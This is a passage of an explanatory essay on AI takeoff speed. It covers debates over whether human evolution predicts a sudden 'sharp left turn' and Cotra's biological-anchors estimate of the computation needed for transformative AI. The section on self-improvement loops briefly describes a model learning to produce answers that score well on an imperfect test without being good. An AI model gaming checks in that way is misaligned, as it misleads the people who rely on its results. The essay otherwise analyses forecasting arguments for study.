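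Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought that this standard would rule out nearly all historical comparisons, because any two cases differ somewhere in how they work. He thought even the carmaker might be informative, since if it had come to dominate the market, that would be worth knowing about the car industry. He also argued that if human civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely have taken it as a sign that AI would develop gradually too. The sudden rise that actually happened must then, in his view, be at least weak evidence that AI will develop suddenly.

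Pope replied that an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. He thinks a human jump was almost certain because so much of what each earlier generation learned was lost, whether or not learning systems have a general tendency to jump. So the jump is not evidence of such a tendency, and the gradual history that Mowshowitz imagined was very unlikely.

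Christiano used the same calculation to limit what the chimpanzee case could prove, but here p is close to 1. Someone who starts with a 20% belief in a general tendency to jump, and is certain of Pope's account, should stay at 20%. But Kulveit's objections are good reasons not to be certain. Suppose this person gives Pope's account a 60% chance of being right, and thinks that if it is wrong, humans had only a 10% chance of jumping without a general tendency. The chance of a human jump without the tendency is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.64. If the tendency would have made the jump certain, the person's belief in it should rise from 20% to about 28%. Mowshowitz is therefore right that the human case remains evidence, but it is fairly weak evidence for anyone who finds Pope's account more likely than not.

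### The fast takeoffs that Pope still allows

Pope does not predict a slow takeoff. He names two ways a fast one could happen, and both depend on feedback between one round of AI training and the next.

One is that AIs contribute to AI research. He expects progress to accelerate sharply around when they contribute more than people do, a possibility that forecasters have since modelled in detail. The other is that AIs deliberately seek out new training data that give them useful abilities. For instance, an AI trying to get better at bioengineering might set up a very fast cycle of gathering and analysing biological data, and outpace human science.

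Pope expects either route to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly release a learning process several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also thinks people could study both routes in advance by experimenting on existing systems. He expects the gains to be less general, too. He argues that humans became capable in so many fields because science kept extending what they could learn from, so an AI should not suddenly become good at everything unless its training data expand to match.

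Mowshowitz still worried about the speed. Many copies of an AI researcher, all working at machine speed, might accelerate the field by orders of magnitude. Even if they took over the work in stages, the whole transition could take only a few years, compared with millennia for farming and centuries for industry. He also thought that both routes closely resembled human culture, in which people work out better ways to teach one another and prepare better teaching material.

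Pope replied that forecasters should use what is known about AI to work out how each feedback loop operates and how fast it runs, rather than rely on resemblance. This seems right, but it limits what the essay achieves. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* removes most of one argument for a fast takeoff, and estimates of takeoff speed then depend on other evidence.

### Ev and autonomous learning

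Steven Byrnes agrees that natural selection is a poor model for AI training, but he thinks a similar worry remains without that comparison. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) imagines a designer called Ev who created humans 100,000 years ago. Ev gave them a powerful learning algorithm and some innate drives, such as hunger and an aversion to pain, and tested small groups in Africa. Ev then left and returned in 2025.

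In this story there is no natural selection and no store of lost learning from earlier species. Yet people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with the brains Ev designed, and nobody supplied them with new training data. Byrnes supposes that Ev has also designed wasps and trees, checked on each after 5,000 generations, and never found anything so surprising. He adds that Ev would be even more surprised on returning after another 100,000 years, so the change was not a one-time move from no science to some.

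In Byrnes's comparison, AI programmers correspond to Ev, training an AI corresponds to the learning a person does in one lifetime, and the 100,000 years correspond to a period in which AIs work things out for themselves. He calls this ability autonomous learning. He imagines locking mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data.

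Byrnes divides this kind of progress into generating and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that others can build on them. He complains that Pope deals only with the first part. Humans pass on far more ideas than other animals do, and so do language models. But a system that absorbs and spreads ideas without sorting them will also spread nonsense, and today people do much of the sorting.

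Pope had described how an AI might sort its own answers. A model produces many answers to a problem, a test picks out the better ones, and the developer trains the model on those and repeats the process. The model keeps improving as long as the test can tell good answers from bad ones. In chess this can go on for a very long time, because the rules always determine who won. Most practical questions have no test that reliable, so the model eventually learns to produce answers that score well without being good. Pope therefore expects the process to stall in most fields.

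Byrnes thinks this underestimates human judgement, which people can improve by thinking, without any external check. Mathematicians built up their subject for centuries before computer programs could verify proofs, largely by developing a sense of which ideas were plausible and fitted together. He makes a similar criticism of Pope's second route to a fast takeoff, arguing that the number of new experiments an AI has run would be a poor guide to its progress. Some scientists learn much more than others from the same amount of measurement, and many discoveries could be made from published data that nobody has analysed properly.

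In early 2025, Byrnes judged that no publicly available model had all three parts to any significant degree. A model could detect a mistake during a conversation but, unlike a person, could not then correct its permanent knowledge.

Pope and Byrnes both expected AI to go far in mathematics because computers can check proofs, and success there does not settle what will happen in economics or military strategy. Still, a model that finds a long and difficult proof has presumably had to judge which ideas were promising well before it had anything to check. That narrows the gap Byrnes described, at least in selecting ideas. Finding a proof does not show that a model can accumulate ideas, since it may carry nothing over to its next problem.

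Byrnes expects a new algorithm or training method to eventually supply whatever is missing. He regards that change as the sharp left turn and thinks it has not happened yet. It could come in a single training run, with abilities that keep rising, but he thinks a more gradual change is more likely, perhaps over a couple of years. He distinguishes it from using more computation and from having AIs do AI research, because the humans in his story did neither. There is a further dispute, about the limits of imitation, over whether training on human writing can lead to this kind of learning at all.

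The story of Ev is a better argument than the original analogy in one respect, because Pope's objection about lost learning does not apply to it. It shows that a learner with a fixed design can go enormously further than its designer would expect. But it is not much help in predicting the speed of a takeoff. Ev's humans needed 100,000 years and achieved little for almost all of that time. To argue for a two-year takeoff, Byrnes has to rely on his views about AI algorithms, which he cannot derive from the human case.

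*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a forum essay from September 2025, tries to reconcile the two sides using the idea of slack, the room a learning process has to develop before an outer process corrects it. Animal brains had a great deal of slack, and so did Ev's humans. The essay suggests measuring how much slack current AI training allows, perhaps by counting the unsupervised reasoning steps between one reward and the next.

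A measurement like that would be useful, but the word covers two different things. Pope is concerned with learning that a system does and then loses, which could make a takeoff sudden if someone found a way to keep it. Byrnes is concerned with learning that nobody supervises, which matters at least as much for whether people stay in control. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. An AI that worked alone for a month and kept everything it learned would learn plenty without supervision and lose hardly any of it. A chatbot that forgot every conversation, while a person checked each of its replies, would lose a lot of learning, but hardly any of that learning would be unsupervised.

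## Whether groups of AI systems could develop a culture of their own

Pope argues that language models start with the benefit of human culture, but inheriting a culture once is different from adding to it continually. A language model absorbs the written record up to some date, and then its parameters mostly stay fixed. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi note in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that the largest models are so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals. Between updates, people still do much of the sorting of ideas that Byrnes described. If AI systems learned to produce, sort and keep knowledge for one another, they might go through a transition of their own.

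### The case for a second boost from culture

A long comment under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues this in detail. The commenter accepts Pope's explanation of the jump in human capabilities but doubts that AI has already had the same benefit. When early humans became able to use accumulated culture, they had little of it to draw on. An AI at a similar point would have the whole internet, so its "boost from culture" could be larger than theirs.

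The commenter is thinking of science more than culture in general, because much of human culture works without anyone understanding it. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Joseph Henrich describes Hadza hunters who make good bows but could say little about what would happen if they used a different wood. Science needs at least some people who understand what they are doing. The commenter suspects that AIs will at some point understand enough to choose what to learn next and to build reliably on their own results, which would make everything they had already read much more useful to them.

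This would be the kind of feedback loop described in *P₂B*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar whose title stands for "Plan to P₂B Better". Most good plans include steps towards making better plans, so a good enough planner keeps improving. The commenter compares two schoolchildren who score 95% and 100% on the same tests. The second is slightly more curious and chooses slightly better books, and is far ahead by the end of university. The commenter also imagines giving copies of a 12-year-old 1,000 years to study the internet, and expects little to come of it, but thinks copies of the same person at 19 might produce something extremely useful.

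Such a threshold effect could arise because a small improvement in reliability makes a large difference over a long chain of results. Suppose each result depends on the one before and is correct 99% of the time. A chain of 100 results is then sound about 37% of the time. If each result is correct 99.9% of the time, the chain is sound about 90% of the time.

Another commenter replied that people of ordinary ability can already use scientific reasoning well, and that the best mathematicians are not ahead because they understand it better. Developers could also use each AI to select or write training data for the next one, so the benefit would arrive in steps. The training data point seems the stronger objection, since developers have an obvious reason to do this and need not wait for an AI to think of it. The evidence for a sharp threshold is also thin, as it comes from one person's impressions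 of how people learn.

### Accumulation among simple learning agents

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether artificial agents can accumulate skills across generations without any human writing to start from. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward. In one version of the experiment, each generation started as new networks with random parameters. A new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, constantly at first, then less and less, and finally not at all. It received no reward for copying.

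Cook and colleagues compared these agents with a single agent that had as much experience as several generations combined. When learning a sequence of digits by guessing, the agents did better after one generation of accumulation than a single agent that had trained for the length of five generations. They also beat a long-trained single agent at visiting goals in the right order on a small grid. On a third task, planning a short route between cities, they outperformed the single agent after two generations but then improved little.

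Part of this gain has little to do with culture. A network that trains for a long time on one task tends to get stuck in patterns it learned early, and a new generation starts without them. Cook and colleagues also got a gain from resetting the last two layers of a single network during training, although combining resets with generations worked best.

In another version, the agents' parameters stayed fixed and they learned only from what they saw during a trial. Cook and colleagues had first trained them alongside an expert that made mistakes. If the expert was too accurate, the agents relied on copying it and later accumulated less, but if it was too erratic, they never learned to copy. Accumulation therefore needed a balance between imitation and exploration, which the researchers had to set themselves.

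### What AI systems could pass on

Language-model agents could pass on much more than a sequence of digits. Patel argued to Henrich that AIs might surpass people at social learning by as much as people surpass other primates. A developer can copy an AI's parameters exactly, so nobody has to spend 20 years teaching the new copy. If the staff of an excellent engineering firm were AIs, the owner could copy the whole firm 1,000 times, including its way of working, which human firms tend to lose as people leave.

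Exact copying does not by itself make knowledge accumulate, however. A thousand identical copies that work on different problems will learn different things, and duplicating one of them preserves only what that copy learned. To combine what they all learned, the developer needs another method, such as a shared written record or further training, and both are less exact than copying.

Henrich found the idea interesting but said he had no strong opinions. He worried about copying too faithfully, because many innovations began as copying errors. Chance meetings also matter, and he cited Silicon Valley research showing that companies refer to each other's patents more often when their employees visit the same coffee shops. A firm frozen at its best might also do badly ten years later, once conditions had changed. He thought keeping many variants could solve this last problem.

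A shared written memory keeps text word for word, but later agents still have to find it, understand it and judge whether it is right. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which language-model agents look for food, reproduce and die, while the texts they write remain for others to use and revise. The agents' parameters stay fixed, so lasting progress has to come from these texts. The agents developed cooperative norms, divided up work, tried to set up governments and produced families of related texts. But they began with a language model's knowledge of human institutions, including governments, so it is hard to tell how much they invented and how much they recalled.

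Developers can instead train models on what other models produce, which stores the lessons in their parameters. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, did this with four language models of between one and four billion parameters. The models solve problems separately, and a solution enters a shared memory only if every other model accepts it. The models also rank solutions for qualities such as clarity. Once the memory holds 1,024 accepted solutions, the models train on them and the process continues.

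Across four tests of mathematics and science, average accuracy rose from about 41.5% to 54.8%. Training each model alone could achieve most of that gain, since the best such method Zhuang tested reached about 50.4%. The group added a useful 4.4 points or so.

Zhuang found that removing the checking reduced average accuracy the most, to 37.8%, which was lower than before any of this training. Accuracy was 45.5% without the training on accepted solutions and 49.6% without the shared memory. The result without checking fits a prediction from one participant in the 2023 discussion of Pope's essay, who said that a model learning from its own output in an endless loop would go "off the rails".

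Checking works best when the models make different mistakes. Suppose half of all proposed answers are wrong, each checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and an answer is accepted only if all three checkers accept it. If the checkers make their mistakes independently, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. If they are identical copies that always agree, about 18% are wrong. Copies are good at preserving knowledge but may be poor at checking it, which gives some support to Henrich's worry about sameness. Zhuang's mixed group improved faster than groups of similar-sized models and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

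It did level off, which is a reason for caution about comparing it with human culture. The experiment also does not test Pope's expectation that this kind of learning will stall in most other fields, because answers in mathematics are easy to check.

### Large teams of agents

A large team of AI agents can divide a problem and combine the results, but its members keep only what someone stores for them or trains into them. Size alone seems to do little to produce a shared culture. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a busy social network for AI agents, and found no robust sign that sustained contact changed the agents' behaviour beyond the drift that would have happened anyway.

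Simpler agents can influence one another more than those on Moltbook did. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports that a population of neural agents trained without any human language developed shared conventions through cultural evolution. Those agents learned from their exchanges through training, which may explain the difference. But accumulation requires later versions to be better than earlier ones, and a convention need not be an improvement, since one word for food is as good as another.

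Teams of AI systems must also wait for results from the outside world. One commenter on Pope's essay imagined an AI that takes an hour to plan an experiment with a 75% chance of success, while a person takes a week to plan one with a 50% chance. If the experiment itself takes three weeks, the AI succeeds only about twice as often. A team could run many experiments at once, but only if it had enough equipment.

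Participants in the same discussion disagreed about how suddenly AIs might begin to accumulate knowledge on their own. One pointed to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and passed human level within days, even though it was among the first systems of its kind to work. Another thought that developers had put little effort into such methods for language models because learning from human text took less computation. This participant was very uncertain, but guessed that learning without human text would take less than 100 times as much computation, and perhaps only five times. If that is right, AIs' own work would probably become more important gradually, as human text ran short, and a sudden transition would need a large and unexpected improvement in the method.

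### Whether models transmit culture or take part in it

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises information about supply and demand, so buyers don't need to know the details. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

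On this view, such technologies depend on individuals who can investigate the world, revise their beliefs and form new goals, because imitation would be pointless if nobody innovated. Large models are most reliable in situations common in their training data and least reliable in new ones, so a larger group of them would mainly spread existing knowledge faster. Farrell and colleagues accept that some future AI might have the missing abilities, but deny that making current designs larger would provide them.

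Farrell and colleagues' view that AI models pass on what people already know explains well where a model's initial knowledge comes from. It fits less well with AI systems that now find new mathematical proofs. Farrell and colleagues also suggest building societies of different models that debate and develop hybrid perspectives, which leaves some room for models to contribute.

James Evans, one of the four authors, has since given AI a more active role. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not better individual brains. Language let people build on knowledge that no one could have reconstructed alone. Writing and bureaucracy went further, so that a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. Evans and colleagues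 expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which could split into copies, specialise and recombine their results.

Their main evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate between several viewpoints, and encouraging that debate made them more accurate. Models also debate more when developers reward them only for correct answers. This is good evidence that discussion helps reasoning, but the debate ends when the model answers, and later debates can't build on it unless someone saves the result or trains on it.

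Both papers treat language models as a compressed product of human culture, so it matters for both whether people keep adding to that culture. In a mathematical model by Acemoglu and colleagues (2026), AI advice makes people less willing to learn for themselves. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut back on learning readily enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the personal advice remains good. This is only a theoretical possibility. If it happened, AI systems would have to replace what people used to contribute before they could add anything more.

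Evans and colleagues also make their prediction conditional on AI following the path of earlier major evolutionary transitions. They drop the comparison between human and chimpanzee brains but still use the distant past to predict what comes next. This history offers very little guidance on speed, because tens of thousands of years separated language from writing, while print spread across Europe within decades.

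## Evolution as an estimate of the computation needed for AI

People who argued about the hominin analogy wanted to know how suddenly humans had pulled ahead of other apes. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) instead used evolution to estimate how much computation it takes to produce human-like intelligence. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when AI might change the world and how much of its money to spend preparing for that.

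She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described that impact as a tenfold increase in the economic growth rate, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She estimated the date by asking when a developer could afford to train a single AI model whose copies would have that effect.

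Forecasters had been comparing computers with brains since at least the 1990s. Cotra told Filan that writers such as Ray Kurzweil had estimated the brain's computing power and predicted that human-level AI would arrive when a computer that powerful became cheap, usually between 2010 and 2030. She thought they had left out the large amount of computation needed to find the right program for such a computer to run. Natural selection once carried out a similar search, so the computation it used gives a rough idea of how much this search might need.

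### Shulman and Bostrom's earlier estimate

The researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had explored this idea eight years earlier in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that, since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do the same before long. The paper separates two versions of this argument. In one, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it somehow. In the other, engineers rerun natural selection on computers, which requires enough computing power to match evolution.

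Shulman and Bostrom estimated that power by counting neurons. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (10^5), they have 10^24 in total. Multiplying by ten to account for all other animals gives 10^25. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s in a very simple model and up to about 10^10 FLOP/s in a very detailed one. The simulation also has to run a billion times faster than real time to fit a billion years of evolution into one year. With the detailed model, the total is 10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9, or 10^44 FLOP/s.

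Their range extends down to 10^31 FLOP/s, although the least computationally demanding neuron models they mention would give about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16 FLOP/s. Computing power had recently been growing by one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would have added only about 15 orders of magnitude.

Shulman and Bostrom thought that engineers could produce intelligence with much less computation than evolution used, because natural selection is inefficient at producing it. Much of that selection takes place in contests between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Natural selection also favours a cleverer animal only if the benefits outweigh drawbacks such as needing more food and growing more slowly. Engineers could select for intelligence directly. The reduction in computation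 might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and Shulman and Bostrom found no good way to narrow this down.

Christiano used much the same fact against the hominin analogy when he argued that selection was not favouring the abilities in which humans pulled ahead. The fact also implies that an estimate of the computation needed for AI is probably too high if it is based on evolution.

### Why observers always find that evolution succeeded

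The estimate could also be too low because people can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. They would see that evolution had succeeded whether it does so on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. If the true figure were one in a thousand, anyone rerunning evolution should expect to need about a thousand attempts, and so about a thousand times as much computation.

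How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a thought experiment in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is put in a numbered room, and one of them learns that their room is among the first ten.

Under the self-sampling assumption, this person should reason as if chosen at random from everyone who exists. They were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also favour possibilities in which more observers exist. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before they learn their room number, and equally likely afterwards.

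The self-indication assumption strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because far more planets would then have people like us. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that this draws a very strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the same assumption, anyone who thought there was any chance of infinitely many observers like themselves would have to become certain of it. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, human evolution does not show whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so other evidence is needed.

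Abilities that evolved more than once are the most useful evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, because observers will always find that the steps leading to themselves occurred, however unlikely those steps were. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants became impressively intelligent on separate branches too. Evolving this much intelligence from a worm-like ancestor therefore probably did not take extraordinary luck.

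All these animals inherited their nervous systems from the worm, however, so evolving the worm itself may have taken luck. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, perhaps because the first to do so takes over the planet. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution should make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible, but that it does not rule out that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve. The evidence is weakest for the last step, from animals like apes to humans, which is the step the hominin analogy is about.

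### Deriving the evolution anchor

Cotra called her estimates biological anchors. The evolution anchor sets the computation needed to train transformative AI equal to all the computation done by nervous systems over evolutionary history. She reasoned that people's methods for designing and training AI might turn out to be "about as efficient as natural selection". Her derivation multiplies three numbers, and Sempere (2022) quotes it in full in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*.

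The first is the time since nervous systems evolved. Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 6 × 10^8 years ago. That is nearly 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

She estimates the number of animals from nematodes, a group of small worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today, and she takes 10^21 as the average number of ancestors alive at any one time. She also assumes that each ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, roughly 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they performed about 10^25 FLOP/s, which over 10^16 seconds comes to 10^41 FLOP.

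Modern nematodes are not the ancestors of humans, but Cotra thought the average ancestor over the whole period was probably about as simple. She also checked whether larger brains would change the total. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, the brains of seven billion people perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than those of the nematodes. The human population has been that large only very recently, whereas the number of tiny animals has probably stayed much the same, so leaving out large brains makes little difference to the total.

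The result is very rough, since uncertainty about nematode numbers alone could move it anywhere between 10^40 and 10^42 FLOP. Cotra also gave the period as 1.2 billion years when she spoke to Filan, which would raise the total almost fourfold. These differences are small compared with the gap between the evolution anchor and the AI of the time. GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train, 18 orders of magnitude less than the anchor.

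Shulman and Bostrom's range is 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP for a simulation that runs for a year. Cotra's figure is towards the lower end, mainly because she assumes far less computation per neuron than detailed neuron models need.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10^41, as he wrote in his earlier essay, *Biological Anchors* (2022). He may have been thinking of Ege Erdil's estimate of 10^45, which Ahuja and Schmidt list in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023). Erdil based it on the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun.

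Ahuja and Schmidt describe the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound. If natural selection needed 10^41 FLOP, developers whose methods are at least as efficient should need no more. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, considers the bound very conservative because machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection's trial and error. That seems right, but the bound is soft partly because evolution on Earth may have been lucky to produce intelligence. The estimate also counts only the computation in nervous systems, and Sempere objects that a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings too.

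### The other five anchors

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, her probability that it was the right guide. She also used five other anchors and reserved 10% for the possibility that transformative AI would take more computation than any of the six suggested. The medians below come from Anson Ho's summary for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

| Anchor | Where the estimate comes from | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
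|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized model that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized model, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
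| Neural network, long horizon | The same model, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than all the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

The weights for the short and long horizons follow Alexander's 2022 essay. Epoch AI's summary swaps them, but the three neural-network anchors add up to 65% in both.

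The lifetime anchor starts from the brain's computing power. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, fires about once a second, and Cotra's central estimate is one to ten FLOP per firing. This gives about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Over 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, a brain would perform 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times as much as GPT-3's training. Cotra raised this to 10^28 because human designs are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because someone would probably have built transformative AI already if it took so little computation. She still gave the anchor little weight, since AI models had always needed longer than people to learn a task.

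For the neural-network anchors, she assumed a model that performs about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times as much as the brain. She then used scaling laws to estimate that training such a model would take roughly 10^30 FLOP multiplied by the effective horizon. The effective horizon is how many seconds the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while a model that plays StarCraft might have to finish a ten-minute game first. The middle of the medium range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 3 × 10^4 seconds, or nearly nine hours, which gives the median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

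The effective horizon was one of the largest uncertainties in the report. A long task does not always need a long horizon, because a model may be able to learn it in pieces. As Karnofsky points out, a model that had learned to write a good next sentence might write a whole essay one sentence at a time, without training on complete essays.

### How the genome anchor also relies on evolution

The human genome contains about three billion letters of DNA at two bits each, or about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. The genome anchor assumes a model that computes about as much per second as the brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, fewer than a hundredth of the number in GPT-3.

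Natural selection searched through genomes, which are short recipes for growing a brain, rather than directly through all possible brains. It tested each genome by letting an animal develop, live and perhaps reproduce. Cotra suggests that developers might search through similarly compact recipes more efficiently by using gradient descent.

A recipe of this kind can be judged only after the brain it produces has had time to learn, so Cotra assumed a long horizon, with years between pieces of feedback. The long horizon gives the anchor a higher median than the short-horizon network, even though it has far fewer parameters. She described the anchor to Filan as halfway between the lifetime anchor, where developers can write down a baby's learning algorithm, and the evolution anchor, where they have to repeat the whole search that produced that algorithm.

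Alexander pointed out that a Japanese plant has a genome 50 times as large as a human's, so genome size is a poor guide to intelligence. Much of the human genome also has nothing to do with the brain. Cotra gave the anchor a low weight because nobody builds AI models like this and similar attempts had not worked very well.

Evolution affects the neural-network anchors too. Cotra estimated how large a model should be relative to a brain by comparing human designs with evolved ones, such as cameras with eyes and solar panels with leaves. She judged that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse. But a transformative model would not need every ability of a human brain, so she lowered the estimate by about one order of magnitude, to ten times the size of the brain. The longest horizons also resemble natural selection, in which an animal lives for years before it is clear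 whether it has reproduced.

### From required computation to a date

Cotra combined the anchors into one probability distribution for how much computation transformative AI would need with the algorithms of 2020. Adding up the anchors' weights from the lowest median to the highest roughly locates the middle of this distribution. The lifetime anchor has 5% of the weight, the short-horizon network brings the total to 25%, the genome anchor to 35% and the medium-horizon network to 65%, so the halfway point falls near the medium-horizon network's median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The actual calculation is more complicated because each anchor is a wide range, and the combined distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude.

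Cotra then estimated how much computation a developer could afford each year. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, and she expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's economy. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years.

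Under these assumptions, by 2045 the price of computation would have halved ten times since 2020, and a dollar would buy about 10^20 FLOP. Spending would have reached its limit, about $440 billion if the US economy grows by 3% a year, so a developer could afford about 4.5 × 10^31 FLOP. If algorithms become twice as efficient every 2.5 years, they would be about 1,000 times as efficient as in 2020. The developer would then have about 4.5 × 10^34 FLOP of effective compute by 2020's standard, slightly more than the 3 × 10^34 required.

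This simple version puts the crossover at about 2045. Cotra's full model gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050. The full model's median is later probably in part because she expected each trend to slow as it approached its limit.

The evolution anchor has little effect on this median because its 10% weight lies far above the middle of the distribution. Replacing 10^41 with 10^45 would hardly change the date. The anchor mainly affects how likely a very late arrival is. The median also changed little when Cotra gave all the anchors equal weight, or used only the three neural-network anchors. Equal weights did considerably change the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years, because the low lifetime estimate then counted for more.

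Cotra called choosing the weights the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". When she released the draft, she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux". Algorithms have since improved much faster than she assumed, which makes her forecast date look late.

### Why the total does not show how sudden the change was

The 10^41 FLOP estimate is a total for the whole history of nervous systems, so it can't be used to tell when intelligence increased. Hominins account for almost none of it. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at fewer than ten million. Even if ten million hominins with modern brains had been alive for the entire seven million years since the split from chimpanzees, they would have performed only about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, or about one part in 45,000 of the total.

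Most of Cotra's total comes from tiny animals, and very little of what they did was a step towards a human brain. The hominins' small share of the total therefore does not measure how much they still had to evolve to reach human intelligence. Cotra's total would be the same whether intelligence rose steadily or in one jump, so the hominins' share is not evidence for a sudden takeoff, in which a little more computation produces far more ability.

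Cotra had a good reason for leaving abilities out, because people who forecast AI by extrapolating its abilities disagree about how to measure them. She told Filan that one person might expect AI to automate 0.1% of jobs, then 1%, then 10%, while another might expect it to match a bee, then a fish, a bird and a primate. These choices imply very different dates, and computation is at least somewhat easier to measure. But the hominin analogy is an argument about what happens between the last two or three stages in a sequence of animals like this one, so Cotra's method leaves it unanswered.

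The same is true of her forecast for AI. She assumes that effective compute grows about tenfold every two and a half years until spending reaches its limit. If a model with a tenth of the required computation would be almost useless, the world would go from nearly useless AI to transformative AI in about two and a half years. If AI were already valuable with one ten-thousandth of the requirement, going from valuable to transformative AI would take about ten years. Both cases fit the same forecast date, and Tom Davidson later had to add an estimate of this gap in computation when he extended Cotra's model to cover takeoff speed.

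## How the evolution estimate fared against the record

Some critics of Cotra's draft denied that anything about AI could be inferred from evolution's computation, while others accepted the comparison but thought she had left out most of the computation. Few stressed her forecast of algorithmic progress, which is the main reason her date now looks about 20 years too late.

### Whether evolution's costs apply to engineers

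Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. In one set in 1988, Moravec expects human-level AI in about 2010, when he thinks supercomputers will match his estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^13 operations a second. He adds that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only about seven years. Yudkowsky replies that the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. He argues that Moravec has a good graph of available computing power but knows almost nothing about how much AI requires, which is enough to ruin the prediction. Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

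In a later conversation, a forecaster estimates that evolution used about 10^43 operations and concludes that AI is very far off. Yudkowsky objects that evolution and engineers use computation in different ways, so the amount evolution needed is a poor guide to the amount engineers will need. Similarly, the fact that a brain runs on about 20 watts is no reason to expect human-level AI to arrive when a computer can run on 20 watts.

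The comparison with watts is slightly unfair, since scaling laws connect training computation with how well a model performs. But those laws come from experiments on neural networks, so they don't show how a FLOP of gradient descent compares with a FLOP of whatever happens inside a nematode. The evolution anchor assumes that the two are worth about the same.

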